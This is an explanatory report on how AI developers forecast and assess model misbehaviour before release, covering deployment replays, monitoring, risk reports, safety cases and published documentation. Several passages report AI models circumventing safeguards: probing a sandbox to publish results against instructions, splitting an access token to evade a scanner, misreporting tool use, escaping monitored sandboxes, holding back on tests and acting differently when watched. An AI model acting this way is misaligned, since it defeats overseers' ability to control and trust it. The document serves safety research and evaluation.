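|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a test of coding ability | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The 5% of real conversations that look like tests mostly come from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The replays in the table have an advantage over a real forecast because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. An unreleased model would continue conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and a capable model might detect the difference.

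OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested forecasts of how often a model would misbehave after release. The tests covered releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about the use of tools. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the true rate would typically be between about 7 and 15.

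The replays also correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 64% to almost 100%. The 13 cases cover only forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half. Across all kinds of behaviour that changed that much, the accuracy was 84%.

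For GPT-5.4, replays scored no better on average than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replays would do better. Replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the 11 that changed substantially. The behaviours that change substantially matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

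The timing also weakens the result a little. The researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved their method after the release and registered new forecasts before looking at the real rates. OpenAI therefore did not have the revised forecasts when it decided to release the model.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without them, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering may fix the worst errors. An automated audit of replays would still have caught calculator hacking when it first appeared, in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues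 consider this limited evidence that replays can reveal new problems, because it involves only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

### Rare failures and long tasks

The severe risks in safety frameworks are far rarer than calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing a case. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have ten such failures a day. Developers could replay more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and correct for the skewed sample, but that works only if old conversations contain the trigger. A new model with a new tool may fail in situations that no earlier user could have created.

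The forecasts in the GPT-5 study also cover a narrow range of uses. The researchers replayed one reply at a time and left out business customers, programmers who use the model through their own software, conversations with attachments, and all coding work in Codex. Models that work on their own for hours, with access to files and networks, pose more of the severe risks.

Replaying that kind of work is harder because each step changes something outside the conversation. If the new model runs a different command from the old one, the recording doesn't contain the result. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead uses a second language model to imitate the tools. It gives this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

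The researchers tried this with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. Another model saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. The judge was a version of GPT-5.4, and a later model might spot signs that it missed.

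Replays are least reliable when a new model does something its predecessor never tried. For example, OpenAI saw a model it had built for very long tasks break an instruction to post its benchmark results only to Slack. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up rather than look for a flaw. A replay of one of their sessions would contain no record of what such a search would find, so the simulator would have had to invent it.

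### Tests built from past failures

OpenAI turned failures like this one into new tests. In another case, the model searched for other systems' private solutions to its problem, and a scanner blocked its command because it contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the command ran. Checking each action separately might not catch this, so OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.

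OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small number of sessions in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones low severity. One of these was a command that would have signalled every process the model could reach to stop, but it timed out before it ran, so the low rating may reflect luck as much as the model's intentions.

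These tests start from situations that really occurred, so the scenarios are not far-fetched. They also suit long tasks better than tests written from scratch. But they cover only failures that somebody has already noticed, and a model does not always repeat its behaviour when a situation is replayed, so a clean replay may be chance. If the developer also trains against these tests, good scores may show only that the model has learned those cases. OpenAI's finding that better scores went with safer real use is some evidence against this.

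Known failures can still recur if the developer doesn't act on them. Anthropic traced its models' intrusions into real computer systems during hacking tests to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that earlier system cards had described both. Earlier testing had detected these tendencies, but Anthropic had not foreseen what they would lead to when a test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

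### Evidence from limited use

The most direct way to learn how a model behaves in real work is to let a few people use it and watch closely. OpenAI found the problems above this way, and by July it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which probes read the model's internal activity, a second model reviews suspicious sessions, automated agents investigate further, and people respond to the findings. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

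A record without incidents is reassuring only if monitoring would have caught them, and monitoring is becoming harder. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The model refused in 64% of all its runs, and AISI had switched off its safeguards. The result therefore measures how well the model can escape unnoticed when told to. The model may rarely try to escape otherwise, but if it did, a monitor could miss many of the escapes.

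Monitors that read a model's reasoning are also becoming less reliable. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed only problems that would take about six. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. Observing a model in real use removes the artificial scenario, but the model may still know it is being monitored.

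Searching old records has similar limits. Anthropic first looked for intrusions in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged. It found nothing else as serious. The second search provides much stronger evidence than the first, but it still depends on Claude recognising misbehaviour by Claude.

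Limited use is also deliberately small and brief. A few hundred employees using a model for a few weeks may never encounter the situation that triggers a rare failure, and their tasks differ from those that millions of customers will give it.

### Sabotage risk reports

None of these methods is sufficient alone, so Anthropic has tried to combine them into an overall judgement. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had in use in the summer of 2025. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a misaligned model would act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a similar report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

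The first of these, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, makes three main claims. The first is that there was little reason to expect dangerous goals, given experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard researchers find it to produce a coherently misaligned model even on purpose. The second is that the alignment assessment found no such goals. The third is that the model could not have undermined that assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. Evaluation awareness bears directly on the third claim.

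METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion, but doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also pointed to some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of reasoning that hides a model's aims.

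From February 2026, Anthropic covered sabotage in risk reports on all its models together. The August report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour nearly everywhere, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. Behaviour tests are better at finding pervasive misalignment. A model that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it has context-dependent misalignment, and could pass every audit.

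Anthropic uses four lines of evidence to assess the risk of severe pervasive misalignment: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes that researchers designed to go wrong, and a review of how the company trained the current models. The conclusion therefore depends less on any single test, but the four lines are not independent. Anthropic's evidence that its earlier models were mostly well behaved comes partly from similar audits, so if the models' awareness of being tested distorted those audits, it weakens two of the four lines at once. The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

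Anthropic kept its rating for Mythos 5.2 at "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. The rating can be right even if the sandbox result is weak evidence, because the rating also depends on monitoring and on limits to what the model can do unnoticed. AISI's tests suggest that both are getting weaker.

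## How is the evidence combined into a safety case?

Anthropic based its rating for Mythos 5.2 on audits, monitoring and a judgment about what the model could do unnoticed. In a safety case, a developer combines such evidence and judgments into an argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Writing out the argument lets readers find its weakest step and challenge it.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that other industries followed after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies mostly showed that their products followed design rules, and critics argued that this did not make them think about the safety of the whole system. There is still little empirical evidence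 that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

### Parts and notation

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch one for an imaginary AI model.

| Part | What the developer states | In the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What "safe enough" means | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
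| Scope | The system, its users and safeguards, and when the case expires | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI monitor reports suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and tools, and for limited further training |
| Argument | Claims that together imply the objective | The model could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried, because it falls below a set of capability limits |
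| Evidence | The support for each claim | Test results, expert advice on where the limits should lie, outside red-teaming, and forecasts of later improvement |

The developer has to start by assuming that the system is unsafe, then argue that it is safe. The argument has to be about outcomes rather than process, because a model could go through the best available tests and still be dangerous.

This makes a safety case more demanding than a report that a model passed the tests in the company's framework. The developer must also explain why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough. In the sketch, the developer has to argue from a set of capability limits to a chance of 1 in 10 million per year, which no test comes close to measuring. Buhl and colleagues say their sketch is only an illustration and might not be sound even for 2024 models.

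Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. In Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation, the main claim is at the top and splits into sub-claims, with the evidence at the bottom. Between levels, the author writes an argument for why the lower items are enough to establish the one above. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Feakins and colleagues use, has goals, strategies and solutions in roughly the same roles. The arguments between levels are easy to leave out, because a test result placed under a claim looks like support even if nobody has explained the connection.

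### A small case for one risk

A hypothetical safety case might address the risk that a well-funded team uses a model to develop a new kind of biological weapon. Its main claim would be that the model will not significantly help such a team over the next six months, as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A. The team would need the model to produce original ideas and pick out the promising ones | Interviews with weapons specialists | The team already has good ideas, and the model saves it years of routine work |
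| B. The developer's tests measure those abilities | Specialists' review of the test tasks | The tasks reward knowledge of published research more than originality |
| C. The model does badly on the tests, even after serious elicitation | Expert red-teaming and a controlled trial | The sample was small, the prompts were poor, or the model held back |
| D. The model will not improve too much within six months | Trends from earlier models, plus a safety margin | Somebody builds a much better scaffold |

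The argument that the model won't help the team much depends on four sub-claims, all of which must be true: (A) the team needs certain abilities, (B) the tests measure them, (C) the model lacks them now, and (D) it will continue to lack them. A larger trial would strengthen only C, and the argument would still fail if A were false. A is also the hardest to test, because it concerns what an unknown group of people would find difficult.

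There are gaps between evidence and claims too. Suppose a dozen biologists report that the model gave them no good ideas. This supports C only if they tried about as hard as a real weapons team would, and the developer has to argue separately that they did.

### Inability, safeguards and trust

The invented case is an inability argument, the kind that existing safety frameworks imply. Buhl and colleagues expect developers of more dangerous models to argue that safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

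An inability argument relies on capability tests and on a threat model that identifies what an attacker, or the model itself, would need to be able to do to cause harm. The argument fails if the model passes the tests. Anthropic came close to this point with Claude Opus 4.6 and fell back on a staff survey about AI research.

A safeguards argument relies on testers attacking the protections. For human misuse, the developer can estimate how long the protections delay an attacker, as in the worked case by Clymer and colleagues. For threats from the model itself, the developer assumes that the model may be hostile and argues that monitoring and restricted access would still stop it. That argument fails once the model can get past the monitors, and AISI's sandbox tests of Mythos 5.2 suggest that some monitors are not far from that point.

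A trust argument relies on behaviour tests, the model's training history and measurements of its internal activity. Greater ability weakens this evidence because a more capable model is better at recognising tests, though it does not directly make the model less trustworthy. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence, which explains how a model produces its behaviour, alongside evidence from tests, comparisons and experts. Trust arguments probably need mechanistic evidence most, because behaviour tests are less reliable when the model can recognise them.

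These arguments overlap. A developer that relies on monitoring has to claim that the model can't disable the monitors, which is a claim of inability. Anthropic's trust argument for Opus 4.6 also included a claim of inability, that the model could not have undermined its own assessment. A developer can therefore stop arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous and still depend on it being too weak to do some particular thing. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

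### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming when deployed inside the company, so they did not have to show that its aims were good.

The argument has two branches. In one, DeepMind claims that a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. It would have to be as good as the most skilled humans at acting without its overseers noticing. It would also need at least a basic ability to know and use facts about itself and its deployment. DeepMind supports the stealth requirement by comparing the model to employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging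 or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as good at hiding as those people. For situational awareness, DeepMind cites expert consensus.

In the other branch, DeepMind claims that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. It ran five tests of stealth. In one, the model has to subvert a task and then remove the traces. In another, it has to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor doesn't catch it. In a third, it has to steer a person's decision without the person noticing. DeepMind also ran 11 tests of situational awareness, most of which require the model to realise that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file.

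If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe in this respect. DeepMind's safety case therefore still holds if it has misjudged one of the model's abilities, provided that severe harm does require both. DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months.

### The outside review

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for safety-critical systems in which a case is finished only when no credible doubt could still change the conclusion. Six of them worked on it about one day a week for three months. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter authors' bias towards their own conclusions. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but had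 little other contact with the reviewers.

The reviewers first struggled to work out what DeepMind was claiming. The main claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which would include harm without scheming, but the text mostly discusses scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and monitors. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products that reach billions of people.

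They then looked for cases where people had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

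The CrowdStrike example seriously weakens DeepMind's comparison with employees, because it shows that ordinary oversight can let through a single disastrous change. Knight Capital is a weaker example, since its losses were less than half the reviewers' threshold. Both incidents were accidents, whereas a saboteur would need some skill at concealment to make a harmful change look innocent. But the change would only have to look innocent until it went live, which probably takes much less stealth than the most skilled humans have.

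The reviewers also argued that a model might need only one of the two abilities. If its instructions or tools already contain the relevant facts about the company, it has less need to work out its situation. If its overseers trust it, or it can persuade them to relax their checks, it has less need to hide. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities. This standard is much harder to meet, because the safety case would fail if either set of tests were unconvincing.

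They found that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness. The tests on covering tracks and evading a monitor were the most informative about stealth. The test on steering decisions was weak evidence against DeepMind's safety case, since models swayed people 35–56% of the time without detection, though this may measure persuasion more than stealth.

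Most of the tests also examined the model by itself, while a deployed agent can save notes, use tools and split a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless. In their own breakdown of the deployed system, the reviewers listed 11 components and said that DeepMind's evaluations tested only one, the language model.

### Did the case inform the release?

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind used the case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 or wrote it only as research. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites the case and reports that an experimental version had not reached an alert threshold. But the version of Google's safety framework released later that year describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The case's reasoning also covered only use inside the company, so it could not have justified a public release without further argument.

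The reviewers applied the standard for a safety case that supports a real deployment decision. By that standard, the undefined terms and missing risk analysis are serious faults, though many of these gaps would be normal in an exploratory paper. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for making its argument unusually explicit and publishing its tests, and said that the shortcomings reflect the state of the field. A developer could prevent confusion about a case's purpose by stating on the first page which decision it is for.

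### Recording doubts

In Assurance 2.0, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a case. Some defeaters suggest that a claim is false, as CrowdStrike does for the claim about human oversight. Others weaken the support for a claim without suggesting that it is false. For example, if a model may have underperformed on purpose, its low scores are weak evidence about its ability.

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted 10 of them in its own paper. These included that a model could act faster than humans can check, that the human baselines were few and noisy, and that the model might have held back on the tests. DeepMind called its defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. In their view, whoever writes a safety case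 has to resolve each defeater or have somebody assess and accept the risk it leaves.

Defeaters can together form a rival argument, which the reviewers call a counter-case. It only has to show that the original argument doesn't rule out harm, not that harm will occur. The reviewers wrote three, arguing that DeepMind's tests could not establish what it claimed, that its reliance on human oversight was unjustified, and that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. On the last point, they ask who controls changes to the model, who checks that the test software works, and who can stop a release under commercial pressure.

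### Probabilities and shared weaknesses

An author could also attach a probability to each claim. In the invented weapons case, suppose that each of the four sub-claims is 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95^4, or about 81%. If they are not, that chance could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. A model may be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so with an 81% chance that the argument is sound, the chance of disaster may be lower than 19%. But the case can't support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 10 million.

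DeepMind's structure is more forgiving, because it holds if the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness. But having a second argument helps much less when the same problem could defeat both. Suppose DeepMind were 90% sure that the model lacked each ability. If the two judgments were independent, the chance of being wrong about both would be 1%. But if the 10% chance of error on each judgment included a 5% chance that the model had both abilities and held back on every test, the chance of being wrong about both would be a little over 5%.

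Similar results are also weaker evidence when they depend on one another. The standard way to weigh a result is by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that failing a test is twice as likely for a model that lacks situational awareness as for one that has it. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks it by 2^11, or 2,048. But nine of DeepMind's 11 tests were variations on the same configuration-file task, and the reviewers estimated that the 11 amounted to about three distinct tests. Three independent failures would multiply the odds by only 8.

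The reviewers used this kind of reasoning but decided not to publish numbers because they thought the inputs were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped too much, and the real disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. Instead, they used grades from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". Readers can see from the grades which claims are weak but can't combine them into a level of risk. Grades seem like the right choice for now, given how much the invented figures above depend on guesses about independence.

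### Somebody to attack the case

The person who writes a safety case usually wants the system to pass. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. An author who has to conclude that the system is "safe enough" may indeed stop looking for problems once the argument reads well.

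Having someone else look for flaws in the case is a partial remedy. DeepMind's reviewers each read the case alone before discussing it, so that the first opinion voiced would not sway the others. Several of their strongest objections had already emerged at this stage. The full review took about four person-months, spread over three months. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after ten weeks, so a review at that pace could finish after the model had been replaced. Reviewers could work faster if the developer gave them its risk analysis and a description of the system, much of which DeepMind's reviewers had to reconstruct themselves.

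The person who makes the final decision also has to understand the case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that this is becoming less likely as release schedules tighten and AI systems write more of the documents. They propose that decision-makers sign a statement of what they do and do not understand about the decision, the system and the safety argument. Others could check the statement by asking the decision-makers to explain the case, predict what would happen if something changed, and say what would change their minds. The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They wrote questions for a decision-maker but have not yet tested whether the questions can distinguish someone who understands the case from someone who has only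 been well briefed.

### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the method behind it. Safety cases are usually recommended for AI because they have worked in other dangerous industries. That reason is no longer persuasive if the AI version leaves out what those industries do.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object to when AI safety cases are started. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and update it until the system goes out of service. AI developers mostly begin with a finished model and argue that tests have found nothing too alarming. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and not just because test planes didn't crash.

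They also lack a systematic analysis of hazards, the possible sources of harm. A safety engineer would list the hazards, remove those that can be removed, reduce the risk from the rest, and record who accepts the remaining risk. AI researchers often consider only catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault, such as a badly specified goal, begins to count when it might cost billions of dollars or only when the model is also scheming. Some published cases also misuse the notation. In one, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack has evidence beneath it with no argument in between. DeepMind's reviewers found the same fault in DeepMind's own case.

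Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative by sketching a safety case in GSN for two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, the case covers measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons, a developer might begin by addressing the dangerous material in the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further protections because that training is imperfect, and then have a named person accept the remaining risk.

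This would improve on a case that begins with the finished model. For example, Moonshot's decision to remove cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs in any argument about that model's safety, but a case built only on final test scores would leave it out. With a list of hazards, developers would also have to explain why they had left any out.

The comparison with aircraft is less convincing. Engineers know a good deal about how an engine's design affects its chance of failing, but AI developers know much less about how a training decision affects what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an engine. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not transfer to AI, and that AI lacks the industry standards from which engineers derive specific safety requirements.

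Their answer to very large harms relies on British safety law, which asks companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". This means companies may stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm could be the end of humanity, almost no cost is grossly disproportionate unless the probability is known to be tiny. A developer would still need an estimate of that probability, which the evidence can't yet provide.

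### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI takes a position between these views. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" in its guidelines for frontier training, published on 28 September 2026 during its pause in training its most capable models. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

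卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure. The documentation has to cover three layers of protection:

- alignment training, including a search for faulty training tasks that reward a model for cheating
- containment, with several layers of security around the sandbox and continual attacks by testers
- monitoring, with a time limit for staff to respond to urgent alerts, after which training pauses automatically

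Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to verify the claims. OpenAI said it was still putting these measures into practice.

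The guidelines answer part of the criticism from safety engineering. Starting the safety case during training makes sense for a risk that can materialise before release, as OpenAI's own incidents had shown. But reinforcement learning usually follows training on a huge body of text, so a case that starts there may come too late to influence the choice of that text. The dissent report is a sensible version of the attack that DeepMind's reviewers carried out and should be much quicker, though its author still works for the company.

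OpenAI is right that it can't honestly promise the rigour of aviation. But an aspiration gives no standard for deciding when the documentation is too weak to go ahead. For now, that decision depends on whether one of a few senior people is willing to use a veto, and some of them also run the research that the veto would stop. Feakins and colleagues are right to want more of the decision settled beforehand, through defined hazards and a named person who answers for the remaining risk. OpenAI's guidelines already provide for the second to some extent, since they make the senior leader in charge of a run accountable for its safety case.

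OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected training as soon as somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. DeepMind's case had only a four-month limit. Its reviewers pointed out that the company would spend those months trying to improve its models' planning and understanding of their situation, which are some of the abilities the case assumed they lacked.

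## What is documented, and who outside the company can check it?

Outsiders could find the faults in DeepMind's scheming case because DeepMind had published it. Most evidence behind a release stays inside the company, so readers depend on what the developer writes down and on the few outsiders it gives access. Developers now produce several kinds of document, and each lets readers check something different.

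| Document | Purpose | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Sets thresholds and the response to crossing them | Whether later decisions fit the rules, and how the rules change | That staff follow the internal procedures |
| System card or model card | Reports the tests and safeguards for one release | Whether the results support the conclusion | That the developer ran the tests as described and left out nothing important |
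| Risk report | Argues for a level of risk across the company's models | Whether the argument holds together, and whether ratings change | Internal evidence, such as monitoring records |
| Misalignment report | Describes one case of bad behaviour | Whether published tests covered that behaviour | That the company reports its worst cases |
| Report to a regulator | Informs an authority, often in confidence | Only what the authority or the company publishes | Nearly everything else |
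| Outside assessor's report | Gives a second opinion | Whether the assessor agrees, and what access it had | That the developer supplied the right model and records |

Misalignment reports are the newest of these. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, includes six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports can cover problems that appear after a system card is finished, but OpenAI chooses which cases to report.

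### What two companies' documents let a reader check

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the fullest example of a safety argument that covers a company's models together. Anthropic's policy requires such a report to cover every public model, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must describe its test results and safeguards, state the risk that remains under each threat model, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also explain any departures from the practices it described in the previous report.

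Readers of the August report can follow the argument behind the "low" rating for misalignment and look for weaknesses. For example, they can notice that the report's lines of evidence overlap without seeing any transcripts. They can also compare successive reports to see when Anthropic has become less confident. But they can't check the number of incidents that monitoring caught, or find out how many it missed.

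The policy also leaves a gap for internal models. If Anthropic decides that one poses significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision, even if staff began using the model earlier.

Google divides its evidence among several documents. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes three for Gemini 3 Pro. The short model card states that the model reached none of Google's Critical Capability Levels, but readers can't check this from the card alone. A separate safety report defines those levels and gives the grounds for release. A methodology supplement identifies comparison scores that came from other companies' own reporting.

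Google also published a separate safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. Readers can compare the report's conclusion about automated AI research with the threshold in Google's framework, but they can't tell how close the model came to that threshold, because it has no numerical value.

In its report on the model Muse Spark, Meta said that the model had probably reached a high-risk category in chemistry and biology before safeguards were applied, and that the remaining risk was acceptable with several layers of protection in place. Samadi points out that this separates the model's ability from the risk of the finished product. Readers can see that the release depended on the safeguards and focus on how well Meta tested them.

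### What a checkable record contains

Samadi compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the stronger ones, an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured ability, through a threshold and safeguards, to the remaining risk and the decision. The weaker ones give polished conclusions without enough detail on the decision rule, the elicitation, the version tested or the monitoring after release. The Claude 4 card runs to 124 pages, but length is a poor guide to quality because a long document can make a key step hard to find.

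The table shows what a usable record of one test might contain. The model is invented, and its developer wants to show that it is below a biology threshold.

| Item | Invented entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Final snapshot, with its hash | The result may not apply to another snapshot |
| Threat model | A novice who wants to make a known virus | Help that is useless to a specialist may be decisive for a novice |
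| Criterion and its date | Add safeguards at 60% or above; fixed on 1 March, two weeks before testing | The developer could otherwise move the line after seeing the score |
| Elicitation | Refusals trained out, web search, ten attempts per task | A low score means little if nobody tried hard |
| Sample and interval | 42 of 100 tasks solved; 95% interval 33% to 52% | The whole interval is below the line |
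| Human baseline | 12 virologists averaged 55% in the same time | The score alone doesn't show how hard the tasks are |
| State of safeguards | Filters off | The result describes the model, not the product |
| Dissent | One of six reviewers wanted a line at 50% | By that reviewer's standard, the interval doesn't rule the ability out |
| Residual risk | Low, mainly because the tasks may omit a useful skill | The reader can see what the developer is accepting |
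| What would void the result | Further training, a new tool, or six months | An old result could otherwise support a changed model |

None of these entries would much help an attacker or a competitor, so secrecy is a poor excuse for leaving them out. Some published cards do well on individual items. Samadi praises OpenAI's o1 card for warning that the tests gave only a lower bound on risk, and that the finished product might perform differently from the near-final version OpenAI tested.

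STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers part of this list for chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it explain what a test measures, how they ran it, and how the results informed their decisions. The standard is for tests of a model's abilities, so a developer could follow it closely and still publish little about safeguards.

Other studies have measured the completeness of the published record differently. Samadi's comparison is qualitative and gives no scores. Kaur's review of nine documents covered only statistics, which were nearly always incomplete. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores general transparency item by item, and its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquires training data. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini has a passage on data, but the passage lists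 broad sources, such as the public internet and partner companies, and no methods. The card would still pass a checklist that required only a section on data.

### What companies leave out

Some omissions protect the public, because a detailed account of how a model solved a weapons development problem could help someone else solve it. Developers can usually deal with this by withholding the questions and answers while publishing the score, the sample size and the human baseline.

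Trade secrets cause more trouble because they are sometimes the evidence itself. To judge whether AI is speeding up a company's research, an outsider needs to know how fast that research is going, and competitors want the same information. This problem arose in METR's October assessment of Anthropic, when Anthropic removed key evidence from the public version.

Anthropic's policy allows redactions to meet legal duties and to protect intellectual property, public safety and privacy, among other reasons. The company promises to disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it. Readers can then tell that an argument is incomplete, but they can't judge from a reason such as "confidential business information" whether the missing passage would change their conclusion.

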